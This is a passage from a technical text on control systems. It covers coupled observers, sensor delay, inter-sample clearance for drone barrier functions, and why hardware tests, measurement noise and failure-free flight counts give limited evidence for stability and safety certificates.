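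They also connect two observers for systems that affect each other, such as two coupled machines. An error in one estimate disturbs the other, which in turn disturbs the first. If the product of the two amplification factors is below one, the error shrinks on each round trip, and the combined observer is stable.

Delay has a similar effect to a wrong estimate. If the sensors report 0.01 seconds late and the controller updates every 0.01 seconds, the controller can be acting on a state 0.02 seconds old. A pendulum turning at 1 radian per second moves 0.02 radians in that time, the same as the angle error above. But this error shrinks as the pendulum slows down, so a short enough delay need not prevent convergence.

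Discrete-time certificates account for the update interval but don't cover what happens between updates. A drone flying at 5 meters per second with 50 updates per second travels 0.1 meters between updates. It could be outside an obstacle at two consecutive updates but pass up to 0.05 meters inside the obstacle between them, so the barrier function needs to include at least that much clearance.

The discrete model can also contain errors. If Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum model calculated the new angle from the old velocity, the angle would be wrong by 0.2 radians after one step at full torque.

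### Tests on the machine

Zhou et al., Hu et al., Wei et al., and Hsu and Tsukamoto tested their controllers only in simulation. Researchers know the true equations and choose the disturbances in a simulation, but on a physical system they first have to find out how large the errors are.

A hardware test can measure the model error directly by comparing each recorded change of state with the model's prediction. If the error exceeds e at any point, the proof does not cover the machine, even if the run goes well. The test is fair only if the controller, V, e and the certified region stay fixed once testing starts.

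Measurement noise makes it hard to check whether V falls. If each state reading is off by up to η, the rate of change estimated from two readings Δt apart can be off by 2Lη/Δt. With L = 2.45, η = 0.001 and readings 0.01 seconds apart, that error is 0.49, so a valid V can repeatedly appear to rise. With readings half a second apart, the possible error is only 0.01, but a brief real rise can go unnoticed. The share of recorded steps at which V rises therefore means little without the noise level and the time between readings.

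Successful flights are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. By the sample count described earlier, 30 independent flights without a failure give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 flights without a failure. A heavier payload, a weaker battery or stronger wind requires new tests, and a new obstacle changes the safety claim itself.

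Successful runs don't confirm the certificate, because a controller can work well even if its V sometimes rises. But if the proof is correct, a single crash from inside the certified region shows that at least one of its assumptions was false. The recorded model errors, state estimates and delays can help engineers find out which.
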